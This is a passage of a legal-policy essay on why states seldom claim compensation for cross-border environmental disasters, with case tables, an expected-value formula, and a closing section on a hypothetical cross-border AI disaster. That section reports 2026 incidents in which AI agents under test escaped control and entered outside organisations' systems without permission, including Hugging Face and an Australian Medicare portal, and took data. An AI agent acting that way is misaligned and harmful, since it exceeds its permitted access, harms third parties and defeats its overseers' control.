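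The judges valued the damage to the ecosystem as a whole. Nicaragua had felled nearly 300 trees, which caused most of the other losses. They found losses of timber, other raw materials, carbon storage and clean air, and habitat. They rejected the claims about natural hazards and replacement soil, partly because the channels had refilled and plants had grown back.

The judges started from Nicaragua's fallback calculation, which applied Costa Rica's method with Nicaragua's own corrections and came to $84,296. They thought this was too low because it assumed that raw materials would recover after one year, gave too little weight to the wetland's biodiversity, and ignored the carbon that the missing plants would have absorbed in later years. They therefore raised the sum to $120,000, or about $19,400 per hectare.

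The judges gave no calculation for the extra $35,704, so a future claimant cannot apply the method to another wetland and predict the result. They defended an approximate figure by quoting the principle in the Trail smelter award that a wrongdoer should not escape payment because the damage is hard to measure. That seems fair to the victim, but the judges would have helped other countries more by showing how much they added for each correction.

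### What happened to the rest of the $6.7 million

| Item | Costa Rica's claim | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Lost environmental goods and services | $2,823,112 | $120,000 |
| Restoration, including replacement soil | $57,634 | $2,708 |
| Running and equipping two police posts | $3,220,787 | Nothing |
| Other costs and expenses | About $610,000 | $236,032 |
| Interest before the judgment | About $500,000 | $20,150 |

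The total award was $378,890.59, twice what Nicaragua had offered but less than six per cent of the main claim of $6.7 million. That percentage makes the Court look less generous than it was, because almost half of the claim was for police posts. The judges refused that part because the posts served border security in general, and Costa Rica had not shown a sufficient link to the wrongful acts. Costa Rica recovered about two-fifths of its other costs.

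The judges were strict about evidence. They refused to compensate Costa Rica for the regular salaries of its officials. When Costa Rica claimed for satellite images that often covered around 200 square kilometres, they awarded it the cost of only 30 square kilometres per invoice. They awarded a third of the cost of a United Nations report because only one of its three sections dealt with the damage in question.

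The Court was more generous about prevention. In 2015 Costa Rica built a dyke across one of the channels to stop it from diverting the river. The two countries could not agree on access by water, so Costa Rica hired a helicopter to carry people and materials. The Court awarded $185,415 for the dyke and the flights to monitor it, almost half of the total. The award included surplus building materials, because the Court considered it reasonable to order too much for such a remote site. That reasoning would help a government claiming precautionary costs after an accident, provided it could first prove a breach. But the dyke was an easy case, because the Court had authorised protective measures in advance.

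Nicaragua paid in full on 8 March 2018, 34 days after the judgment and 25 days before the deadline, according to the International Court of Justice's *Nicaragua transfers the total amount of compensation awarded to Costa Rica* (2018). The Tico Times' *Nicaragua pays Costa Rica for environmental damages* reported that Costa Rica's foreign minister, Manuel González, said such actions would help the countries build a better relationship. Both governments had claimed victory, according to LatinNews. Nicaragua could easily pay such a small sum, so we can infer little from its promptness about how a state would respond to an award of billions.

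### What the two claims had in common

| Condition | Ecuador v. Colombia | Costa Rica v. Nicaragua |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate state conduct | A government spraying programme | Channels dug by the state, with soldiers present |
| One identifiable source | Colombian spraying, though the damage was disputed | Nicaragua's digging, which it admitted |
| Continuing harm | Repeated spraying, which could resume | Occupation of the land, then new channels in 2013 |
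| Treaty route to court | Pact of Bogotá and the 1988 drug convention | Pact of Bogotá, plus both states' declarations |
| Relationship already in dispute | Diplomatic relations broken off after the raid | A dispute over who owned the land |

Two cases cannot show which of these conditions are necessary, especially two from the same region that relied on the same treaty. A route to court is not sufficient, since the governments downstream of Sandoz had one and did not use it. The third condition, continuing harm, probably matters most, because it gave both claimants a reason to sue that had little to do with compensation. Three of the four orders Ecuador requested were about its territory and future spraying, and one was about payment. Costa Rica wanted its land back and would surely have sued even if Nicaragua had not felled any trees. Its case took more than seven years, and its legal bills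 may well have exceeded the $378,890.59 it was awarded.

After most accidents, such as a reactor fire or a dam collapse, a court has nothing left to stop. A claim is then mainly about money for past damage, and the claimant has to prove carelessness to get it. Costa Rica did not have to prove carelessness, and Ecuador never had to prove its case. Ecuador's case is somewhat closer to an accident, because Colombia was aiming at coca on its own side of the border and the herbicide drift was a side effect. But Colombia sprayed again after the first complaints, when it knew of the risk, so the later drift is hard to call accidental.

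Canada's claim over the Cosmos 954 satellite is a better precedent for claims after accidents, because the crash was unintended and was already over when Canada made its claim. But Canada could rely on a strict liability treaty.

The 2018 judgment is a better guide to what an accident's victims could recover once a state is found responsible. After a spill like the one on the Rhine in 1986, a government could now cite the Court's ruling that damage to the environment is compensable "in and of itself", and it would not need to put an exact price on the damage. It would still need good records of the river before the spill, and at $19,400 per hectare the award would probably not be large.

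## Why governments hold back: the cases compared

Ecuador and Costa Rica each had a court that could hear its claim, and in both cases a neighbouring government's own agents were causing the damage. Few other affected states met both conditions.

| Case | Source state | Operator solvent? | Court or tribunal available? | Relevant treaty in force? | Who paid | Share of loss covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
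| Trail smelter | Canada | Yes | Only by special agreement | None on fumes | Canada, after early payments by the company | The agreed damage up to 1932, then under 4% of the American claim |
| Lucky Dragon | United States | State-run | No | No | United States, ex gratia | 28% of Japan's estimate |
| Marshall Islands | United States | State-run | Not after 1986 | Yes, with a waiver of claims | United States, through a capped fund | About 7% of later awards |
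| Cosmos 954 | Soviet Union | State-run | Claims commission, not binding | Yes, with strict liability | Soviet Union | Half the claim, a fifth of the cost |
| Chernobyl | Soviet Union | State-run | No | No | Taxpayers in the affected states | Nothing from the Soviet Union |
| Sandoz | Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sandoz and its insurer | Unknown (CHF 43 million for about 1,100 claims) |
| Iran Air 655 | United States | State-run | Yes, though contested | Yes, on aviation | United States, ex gratia | Never assessed |
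| Baia Mare | Romania | No | Yes | Yes | Nobody | Nothing of about $100 million |
| Herbicide in Ecuador | Colombia | State-run | Yes | Yes | Colombia, by settlement | Never assessed |
| Costa Rican wetland | Nicaragua | State-run | Yes | Yes | Nicaragua | Under 6% of the claim |
| COVID-19 | China | No operator identified | Doubtful | Yes, on notification | Nobody | Nothing |

The source state paid in seven of these eleven cases. In six of the seven, the state had done the damage itself. Trail was the only case in which a state paid for damage done by a private company. Courts and treaties made less difference than one might expect. Hungary got nothing even though it had both, while Japan received its money within a year without either.

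### The explanations, from strongest to weakest

Governments hold back most reliably when someone else is already paying, as Sandoz did on the Rhine. Doeker and Gehring describe how governments built this outcome into their treaties on oil spills. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and the owner's liability under the old maritime law came to $48. Britain asked the United Nations' shipping agency for better rules. The treaties that followed made tanker owners strictly liable and added a compensation fund financed by the oil industry. Governments never seriously discussed making the state where a tanker is registered liable, and they would not guarantee their own oil companies' contributions to the fund. Doeker and Gehring argue that a private scheme that works discourages claims against governments, so governments have little reason to agree on what they themselves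 would owe.

The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) apply the same order of payment to dangerous activities in general, with industry or state funds covering what the operator cannot pay. The commission observed that states had themselves accepted liability essentially only for space activities.

Baia Mare counts against this explanation, because Hungary had no other payer left and still made no claim on Romania. *Who Pays?* (Suttenberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case that would test it better, in which an accident at a French reactor contaminates Germany's Black Forest and the cleanup costs more than the operator's insurance and assets can cover. Suttenberg, a lawyer at the American nuclear regulator, thinks the nuclear treaties can cope with cross-border environmental damage of up to about $1 billion. Germany would have to absorb anything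 above that or claim it from France. Suttenberg thinks Germany should win, but only after years of complicated litigation. No government has yet faced that choice under these treaties.

The lack of a court explains nearly as much. Nobody could force the Soviet Union into court after Chernobyl, and West Germany gave this as a reason for dropping its demand. In the Rhine case, however, any of the downstream governments could have had a tribunal sitting within a year, and none wanted one. Access to a court is therefore not enough to produce a claim, but without it a claimant gets only what the other government is willing to give.

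Governments may hold back because the source state seems too powerful to be made to pay, or too poor. The first reason fits Chernobyl, since British ministers thought it unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour a claim. Yet five years before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had paid Canada half of what Canada claimed over Cosmos 954, though the sum was small and Moscow had accepted liability for satellites in advance. Poverty is a weaker reason, because Romania could have paid in instalments.

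Australia's experience in 2020 is the best evidence that claiming compensation harms diplomatic relations, because China restricted Australian exports after Australia had asked only for an inquiry. In the Trail case, by contrast, the United States pressed a close ally for years, and the two governments ended up designing a tribunal together. The diplomatic explanation should be treated with caution because ministers rarely admit that they gave up compensation for their citizens to keep a neighbour friendly. Historians tend to infer this motive when no other explanation fits, as with Hungary.

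Proof was the main obstacle over COVID-19, where a claimant could not even say which Chinese failure had started the outbreak. It was a minor obstacle on the Rhine, where samples tied the pesticides to one warehouse. A report to the International Law Commission (2004) argued that victims should not have to prove negligence in complex processes whose risks the industry keeps secret. It also proposed that anyone weighing causation should consider how dangerous the activity was. Even under such rules, the governments affected by Chernobyl would have had to justify their precautions.

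Fear of setting a precedent could explain why Britain held back in 1986, since its acid rain and its nuclear site on the Irish Sea exposed it to claims from other countries. It doesn't explain Hungary's restraint, because Hungary lies downstream of nearly all its neighbours and would more often be making claims than facing them. The fear probably influences governments more when they write treaties than when they decide whether to claim. According to Doeker and Gehring, western European governments, reactor suppliers and insurers negotiated the first nuclear liability treaty, and no one represented possible victims. All the negotiators wanted nuclear power to go ahead, and they set the operator's liability low enough to insure.

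Unclear law lowers the value of a claim, but it has seldom stopped a government from making one. Doeker and Gehring begin their explanation with the vagueness of the law, especially the standard of care. Cosmos 954 supports them, because Canada had the clearest rule of any claimant and used it. But the Rhine governments had a fairly clear treaty and did not use it, while Japan got $2 million on a legal theory that the United States never accepted.

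### The choice as a calculation

Most of these explanations can go into one inequality. A government that cares only about money should claim only if

**P(court) × P(breach) × share of loss recoverable × P(collection) × loss > legal costs + diplomatic costs + precedent costs**

P(court) is the chance of getting the other state before a court or tribunal. P(breach) is the chance of then proving that it broke international law, and P(collection) is the chance that it pays the award. The share recoverable is the part of the loss that judges would accept as proven and not too remote from the breach. The loss should exclude anything others have already paid for.

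Suppose an accident costs a neighbouring country $400 million. Its lawyers see a one-in-ten chance of reaching a court and put each of the other three factors at one half. The claim is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $400 million, or $5 million. Lawyers and experts for a long case could cost that much, even without counting the damage to relations with the country being sued.

| Change to the example | Expected recovery |
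|---|---|
| None | $5 million |
| A court is certain | $50 million |
| Breach is certain | $10 million |
| The whole loss is recoverable | $10 million |
| Collection is certain | $10 million |
| All three of these are certain, but the court is not | $40 million |
| The operator has already paid 90% of the loss | $0.5 million |

Access to a court matters most in this example. Guaranteeing it raises the value of the claim tenfold, more than perfect evidence, full recovery and certain payment combined. Access has the largest effect because its assumed value is the lowest, and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

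An operator's payment has an equally strong opposite effect, because it reduces the loss left to claim. If a court is certain but the operator has already covered 90 per cent of the loss, the claim is worth $5 million again. The Rhine governments were in roughly that position in 1987.

The inequality can also be used to infer how much a government valued not claiming. Hungary could have insisted on arbitration with Romania over a loss of about $100 million. If the chance of proving breach was 0.6, the recoverable share 0.5 and the chance of collection 0.8, the claim was worth $24 million. If the case would have cost $5 million to run, Hungary's decision not to insist on arbitration makes sense only if good relations with Romania, and any other benefits of not claiming, were worth at least $19 million to it. That is quite plausible, since both countries were negotiating to join the European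 Union.

The formula leaves out settlement. Canada received payment for Cosmos 954 without going to a tribunal, and in the $400 million example, a one-in-four chance of a $40 million settlement would add $10 million, twice the expected value of going to court. The formula also treats its factors as independent, although a state that has agreed to go to court is probably more likely to pay if it loses.

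The test also ignores the value of stopping the harm, so Costa Rica's case would easily fail it. Argentina took Uruguay to the International Court of Justice in 2006 over pulp mills on their shared river, mainly to stop the mills. In 2010 the court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but it awarded no money.

Victims suffer much of the loss, but only their government can bring a claim, and it bears the legal expense and diplomatic strain of doing so. It may therefore decline a claim that its fishermen would have thought well worth bringing.

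### Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, run by the private company TEPCO. Japan belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties, but its own law made the operator liable without limit. By late October 2012 victims had received about ¥1,333.5 billion (roughly $17 billion), according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019). Almost all of it went to people in Japan. TEPCO could pay only because the Japanese government kept it solvent.

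No other government claimed compensation. The simplest reason, which the usual list omits, is that there was not much to claim for. The wind carried most of the fallout over the Pacific, and other countries' costs were largely for testing food and banning imports. Japan itself brought the one interstate case that followed. In 2015 it challenged South Korea's restrictions on Japanese seafood at the World Trade Organization, and it lost the main points on appeal four years later.

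South Korea came closer to suing in April 2021, when Japan approved the release of 1.3 million tons of treated but still radioactive water into the sea. President Moon Jae-in told officials to look into a case before the international tribunal for the law of the sea, VOA reported. But South Korea still had not sued when the release began in August 2023. Both countries belong to the law of the sea convention, which provides for compulsory settlement of most disputes about marine pollution, so South Korea did not hold back for lack of a court. A new president was repairing relations with Tokyo, and the IAEA had found the plan consistent with international safety standards, which would have made harm very hard to prove.

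Private groups did no better. That month a court in Busan dismissed their suit against TEPCO for lack of jurisdiction, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Lawsuit to Ban the Discharge of 'Fukushima Contaminated Water'*.

### The Songhua River

On 13 November 2005, an explosion at a chemical plant in the Chinese province of Jilin released about 100 tonnes of benzene and nitrobenzene into the Songhua River, which flows into the Amur on the Russian border. The authorities kept the spill secret for days, until the city of Harbin had to cut off its water, according to AsiaNews' *Company only fined for benzene slick in Songhua River*. UN News' *Lessons from China's chemical plant blast should influence policy* reported that the United Nations Environment Programme thought the spill was probably one of the largest cross-border chemical spills into a river in recent years.

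At first, Russian officials talked much as Hungarian officials had in 2000. Viktor Shudegov, who chaired an environmental committee in the upper house of parliament, said Russia would sue in international courts because China was unlikely to pay voluntarily. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *China's Chemical Spill Irritates Relations with Russia* also records that China's foreign minister apologised on 26 November, before the slick reached the border, and that China began briefing Russia daily.

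In December the two sides agreed to take up to 72 water samples a day and divide each into three, with one part kept as a control in case of arbitration, but the controls were never needed. When the governor of Khabarovsk said that the slick would cost his region 200 million roubles, about $7 million, President Putin's envoy promptly told him to assess the damage first. By January officials had stopped mentioning compensation, and Shudegov was proposing that both countries require dangerous plants to carry insurance. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Damage Control for Russia and China After Chemical Spill* (2006) attributes the change to the two governments' wish to protect their "strategic partnership".

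This is a better example of diplomatic concerns deterring a claim than anything in the table. The operator belonged to a huge state oil company that could easily have paid, and water samples were being collected every day. However, pollution near Khabarovsk was below the permitted limits, so the loss was small. With the same assumed values as before, a $7 million claim would have been worth less than $90,000, which is little compared with the value of good relations with China. Nollkaemper (2010), in *Cluster-Litigation in Cases of Transboundary Environmental Harm*, mistakenly puts the plant in Harbin but notes that Russian victims could in theory have sued the company or the Chinese state, or relied on the Russian government to claim. He treats the aftermath as evidence that suing a foreign state over pollution is a "non-starter" in much of the world.

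### Smoke from Indonesia

Forest and peat fires in Indonesia, many of them on or near plantations, have sent smoke over Singapore and Malaysia for decades, but neither country has brought a claim against Indonesia. This is the hardest of the three events to fit to the pattern because the harm is both recurring and expensive. Recurring harm gave Ecuador and Costa Rica their strongest reason to sue, and Singapore's environment minister put the country's losses from the 2015 haze at about S$700 million.

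The lack of a court is part of the reason, since Indonesia does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Indonesia ratified the 2002 regional treaty on haze only in 2014, and the treaty leaves disputes to negotiation and has no provision on compensation. Still, these countries do use the Court when they want to. Indonesia and Malaysia agreed to take a dispute over two islands there, and Malaysia and Singapore did the same over another island. Indonesia has not consented to a case about smoke, and its neighbours have not pressed hard for it to do so. Companies from Singapore and Malaysia own some of the plantations, so Indonesia could also have answered a claim by pointing to their role.

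Singapore targeted the companies instead. Its Transboundary Haze Pollution Act of 2014 applies to conduct abroad. A company that causes or contributes to haze in Singapore can be fined up to S$100,000 a day, to a maximum of S$2 million, and people harmed by the smoke can sue it. The law also makes responsibility easier to prove. If satellite images and wind data link the haze to a fire, a court presumes that whoever owns or occupies the burning land is responsible, unless they can show otherwise.

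The Act has been much less useful in practice than its text suggests. Singapore's officials could demand documents from companies, but the land, the witnesses and most of the managers were in Indonesia. In 2016 they obtained a court warrant against the director of an Indonesian company who had failed to attend an interview. Indonesia protested, even though Singapore had avoided accusing the Indonesian state. Singapore secured no convictions under the Act in its first decade, and even the maximum fine is less than a third of one per cent of the 2015 loss.

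The haze and the Songhua spill together suggest that the risk of harming diplomatic relations should rank higher as a reason to hold back than it would on the older cases alone, perhaps level with the lack of a court.

### Claims and payments that left no record

All these disputes are well documented, most of them because they were large or went badly. Settlements that worked are much harder to find. The court order that ended Ecuador's case left out the $15 million, and the Dutch government would not say how much 3M had paid. If the farmers' association at Trail had not forbidden separate deals, that famous pollution case might have ended in a few payments recorded only in a local archive.

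States may have made many more ex gratia payments than we know of. The 2004 report to the International Law Commission says such payments to victims are "customary" where an operator is exempt from liability, for instance because war or an extraordinary natural event caused the damage. It gives no examples at that point, so this is hard to check. A dozen unknown payments of this kind would outnumber the cases in the table.

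Decisions not to claim leave even fewer records. Britain explained why it had not claimed over Chernobyl only ten years later, and only because a former minister asked. Many governments must have taken legal advice after pollution killed a stretch of river, then decided not to claim. Records are therefore missing both for claims and for decisions not to claim, and nobody can say what proportion of cross-border accidents leads to a demand for money.

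International courts publish lawsuits between states, so it is safe to conclude that governments rarely sue each other over accidents. It is much less certain that they rarely ask for compensation, or rarely get anything when they ask quietly. Small losses between friendly neighbours are the most likely to end in a discreet payment, so the famous cases probably understate how often polite requests succeed.

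## Which routes to compensation would be open after a cross-border AI disaster

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, repeatedly entered outside organisations' systems without permission. The damage was tiny compared with Chernobyl or Baia Mare. But some victims were in different countries from the developers, so these incidents give a first idea of how governments react when a foreign company's AI does harm.

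### The intrusions of 2026

In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 9 July. Hugging Face is based in New York but has French founders and an office in Paris. According to Fortune (2026), the company disclosed the intrusion a week later, OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July, and the agents had also entered the systems of Modal Labs, another American company.

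OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the organisations affected, including the German site DseWiki, the Wikimedia Foundation in San Francisco and several Australian government websites. OpenAI also warned dozens of others that its agents had entered their systems. In some cases the agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

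After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) does not name the organisations or their countries. Anthropic could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, and it has since notified everyone affected. Meta and Google disclosed that their agents had also entered outside systems during tests.

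In another incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a state body, reported on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If that test had damaged a foreign company, the company's government could have attributed the conduct directly to Britain. In the other cases, a government could only have complained that the United States had supervised a private company badly.

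Nobody seems to have announced a payment to any of the victims. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He also wanted complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had not agreed by late July. Anthropic said it was working with the affected organisations to repair the damage, but did not mention money.

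### How governments responded

The clearest cross-border case is Australia's. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and staff read it the next day. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs these events from documents tabled in parliament. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

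Australia therefore waited 84 days for a warning, while Sweden had waited two days after Chernobyl and Hungary one day after Baia Mare. The comparison is not quite fair to OpenAI, because it did not know about the intrusion for most of that time, but about four weeks still passed between its staff recording the incident and the warning. The duty to warn in the Corfu Channel judgment would not have helped Australia much, because it binds governments, and the US government may not have known about the intrusion.

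After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare portal, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Open Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data*, 2026). He also announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges against the company (Broadband Breakfast, *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and set out a plan for an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). No protest from the Australian government to the US government seems to have become public, though ministers may have raised the matter privately.

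A claim against the United States would have been worth very little. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patients' records, so Australia's loss was mostly the time officials spent investigating and repairing the portal. In 2018 the International Court of Justice refused to compensate Costa Rica for its officials' regular salaries. According to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026), OpenAI's own review of its agents was costing it more than $500,000 a day. One day of that review may well have cost more than Australia spent in total.

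In October the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, also sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisation in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc, 2026).

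The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales, but a fine would not compensate anyone the company had harmed. Lawyers dispute whether the Commission can impose one here, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. The Commission does not need permission from the United States to act, because both companies sell their products in Europe.

In the United States, the nonprofit LASST sued in September to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. California sued in November, calling the company's conduct a public nuisance and seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that other developers share (Farrell, 2026, *Open AI hit with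 lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). Both suits mainly aim to stop harm that might continue, which is also why Ecuador and Costa Rica went to court.

### A $300 billion loss in 30 states

Suppose a model from a developer in state A causes $300 billion of loss in 30 other states. The developer has $60 billion in insurance and assets that courts can reach. If all claimants are paid in proportion to their losses, they get 20 cents on the dollar, so a state that lost $12 billion gets at most $2.4 billion.

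These figures are invented, but software has already failed in many countries at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers worldwide. One estimate put the direct loss to the largest American companies alone at $5.4 billion. No government is known to have asked the United States for compensation.

The $2.4 billion also depends on equal sharing, which normally requires a bankruptcy court or a settlement that binds everyone. If claimants could collect in the order they won their cases, five states with losses of $12 billion each would take the whole $60 billion and the other 25 would get nothing. State A's own people would probably be victims too. If they had lost another $100 billion, everyone's share would fall to 15 cents per dollar of losses, and the $2.4 billion would fall to $1.8 billion.

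| Route | Who must prove what | Where it is most likely to fail | Value to a state that lost $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on state A | The affected government: lack of due care, causation and loss | No court without state A's consent | $0.24 billion, on the odds assumed below |
| Suits against the developer | Victims: usually fault or a defect, plus causation and loss | The money runs out | At most $2.4 billion |
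| Settlement with the developer | Claimants document losses, with no finding of fault | Too many claimants to bind | At most $2.4 billion, but sooner |
| Ex gratia payment by state A | Nothing that a court would test | State A does not want to pay | $0.8 billion to $6 billion at the rates of some earlier payments |
| Victims' own governments | Victims: loss covered by domestic rules | The government cannot afford it | Up to $12 billion, from its own taxpayers |

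### A claim on state A

Suppose an affected government has a 0.2 chance of getting state A before a court, a 0.4 chance of proving breach and a 0.5 chance of collecting, and that half of its loss is recoverable. By the formula used for the earlier cases, a $12 billion claim is worth $0.24 billion (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $12 billion). If the developer has already paid $2.4 billion, the claim for the remaining $9.6 billion is worth about $0.19 billion.

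The chance of reaching a court may be lower than 0.2, because most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and neither country accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Some American allies, including Germany and Japan, have old treaties of friendship and commerce with the United States that let either side take disputes about those treaties to the Court. But these treaties mainly protect each country's citizens and property on the other's territory, so they are poorly suited to a claim over damage that an American model does in Tokyo.

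The intrusions of 2026 have made it easier to prove a breach. After more than 80 losses of control at a single company, a government that hosts such companies could hardly say it had no reason to expect another. Under the Court's 2025 climate opinion, a state must also take more care when the risk is serious and the state is rich. A claimant would still have to persuade the judges to apply that standard to damage from software.

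Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, worries that autonomous systems weaken the link between human decisions and harm, so that attribution becomes "formally possible but substantively attenuated". This is less of a problem for compensation claims, because the claimant would rely on state A's own failure to supervise the developer. The model's autonomy would be a bigger obstacle to proving that supervision would have prevented the disaster.

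Anthropic's account of its incidents has evidence for both sides of that argument. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if its partner's test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. An inspector could have checked that, just as one could have spotted a corroding valve at the fertiliser plant. But Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning that a model would behave so badly. If the developer's own specialists missed the problem, state A could argue that its inspectors would have missed it too, so its lack of inspections made no difference.

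The share of losses that could be recovered is hard to guess. Much of the loss would fall on firms that the model harmed only indirectly, through their suppliers, banks or customers. The Trail Smelter arbitrators refused to compensate traders for indirect losses of this kind. Other firms would have switched off unaffected systems as a precaution, and a tribunal would ask whether each shutdown had been reasonable.

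Governments have already passed up a stronger claim over digital damage. The NotPetya malware of 2017 was aimed at Ukraine but spread through global networks and cost companies billions of dollars, as Sayapin notes. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, so a claim could have rested on the state's own actions rather than on a failure to supervise. They responded with sanctions and criminal charges, but no government is known to have claimed compensation from Russia.

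### Suits against the developer

In the scenario, the developer has most of the money, and victims can sue it without accusing any government. But in many countries they would have to prove that the developer had been careless, and they would need its records to do so. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives an early example of how hard even a simple case can be. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal abroad. He had one clear injury and one possible defendant, yet the case raised questions about which country's courts and law applied, and he did not go ahead.

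The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give European consumers a better rule. It covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026 and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove one. However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and it does not cover a firm's lost business, which would probably be most of the $300 billion. It would also help little if the model escaped from a test, as in 2026, because a model still in testing is probably not yet a product on the market.

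Business customers face another obstacle in their contracts, which often limit what a software supplier owes to roughly what the customer has paid. Delta Air Lines put its loss from the CrowdStrike outage at about $500 million, and has had to argue gross negligence to get around such a limit. A hospital or bank with no contract with the AI developer would not be bound by the limit, but would have to show that the developer owed it a duty.

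Victims could sue at home or in state A. A home court would be more convenient, but if the developer's assets were in state A, the victims would need a court there to enforce the judgment. Suing in state A avoids this second step, but the court may decline to hear the case. After the Bhopal gas disaster, the Indian government sued the American company Union Carbide in New York, and in 1986 a judge sent the case back to India. India settled in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what it had claimed. Victims of an AI disaster would have a better argument for keeping their case in state A, since the developer's engineers and records would be there, while most of the evidence about Bhopal was in India.

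The $60 billion could shrink before anyone received it. Lenders with security over the developer's chips and data centres would be paid first. Insurers might refuse to pay, as some did after NotPetya, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. The drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion, settled with the last of its insurers only in 2024. Tran reports that large insurers have begun to offer policies for losses from AI errors, but these are pilot schemes that cover far less than $60 billion.

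### A settlement with the developer

A settlement would save claimants from having to prove fault and could pay them sooner from the shared pot of money. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $2.4 billion that arrives after ten years of litigation is worth about $1.5 billion today. A settlement that paid $1.8 billion after one year, or 15 cents on each dollar claimed, would be worth about $1.7 billion. A government could therefore reasonably accept a quarter less than its full share.

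Sandoz could settle because it had claimants in four countries and could pay what it owed them. The developer in the scenario would have claimants in 30 countries and owe them five times what it had. Claimants who settled would accept 15 cents on the dollar, while those who stayed out could still sue for their full losses. A deal would probably need a bankruptcy court in state A to bind all the claimants, and foreign governments would have to trust that court to treat their citizens as well as state A's.

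The developer would want a release from all further claims, and might ask for it to cover state A as well, much as Japan's 1955 release covered American contractors. A government that valued its remaining claim on state A at $0.19 billion would have good reason to give it up for slightly more, even though its unpaid loss would be $9.6 billion. State A could settle 30 such claims for about $5 billion.

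Delangue's request to OpenAI suggests a kind of settlement that did not exist on the Rhine. A developer can compensate a victim partly with services, such as computing power or help repairing damaged systems, that cost the developer less than they are worth to the victim. But few governments would want more software from the company whose model had caused a disaster.

### An ex gratia payment by state A

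If state A paid at the rate the Marshall Islands received, measured against later awards, a state that lost $12 billion would get about $0.8 billion, compared with $3.4 billion at the Lucky Dragon rate and $6 billion at the Cosmos 954 rate. State A would pay all 30 states a total of about $20 billion to $150 billion. Even the lower figure is more than a hundred times the Marshall Islands fund, the largest of the earlier payments.

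A large economy could afford an ex gratia payment, so the difficulty would be political. Unlike the governments that made the earlier payments, state A would be paying for a private company's mistake, and its legislators would ask why the money was going abroad while their own voters were still waiting for compensation. A government would be more likely to pay if its own agency had been running the model, as the British institute was in August 2026.

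State A would also decide whether to keep the developer solvent, as Japan did with TEPCO after Fukushima. It might well do so if it considered its AI industry vital to national security. Foreign victims would benefit, because a company that stays in business can pay them out of future income. But State A could instead protect the company from their claims, as when the United States closed its courts to the Marshall Islanders in the agreement that set up their fund.

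### Payment by the victims' own governments

West Germany used this route after Chernobyl under a law it already had, whereas few countries have anything similar for damage by foreign software.

The sums could also be much larger relative to GDP. By October 1986, West Germany had paid or set aside about 0.02 per cent of its GDP. For a country with a $500 billion economy, $12 billion is 2.4 per cent, a share more than a hundred times as large. A rich country could borrow the money, but a poor one might have to leave most of its people uncompensated. It would also be the least likely to have lawyers in state A or a seat at the settlement talks. Tran similarly warns that relying on private insurance would leave victims worse off in countries with weak insurance markets.

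### How far the earlier disasters are a guide

How much of their loss victims could recover depends on the developer's assets relative to the damage. An AI developer may be much richer than Sandoz, whose bill was CHF 43 million, and a developer inside a large established company such as Google would have more to pay with than one that stands alone. But the loss in the scenario is five times the developer's reachable assets. Hungary's claim was about 3.6 times what Aurul's plant had cost to build, so the victims in the scenario would be in a position closer to Hungary's than to that of the French fishermen in 1986.

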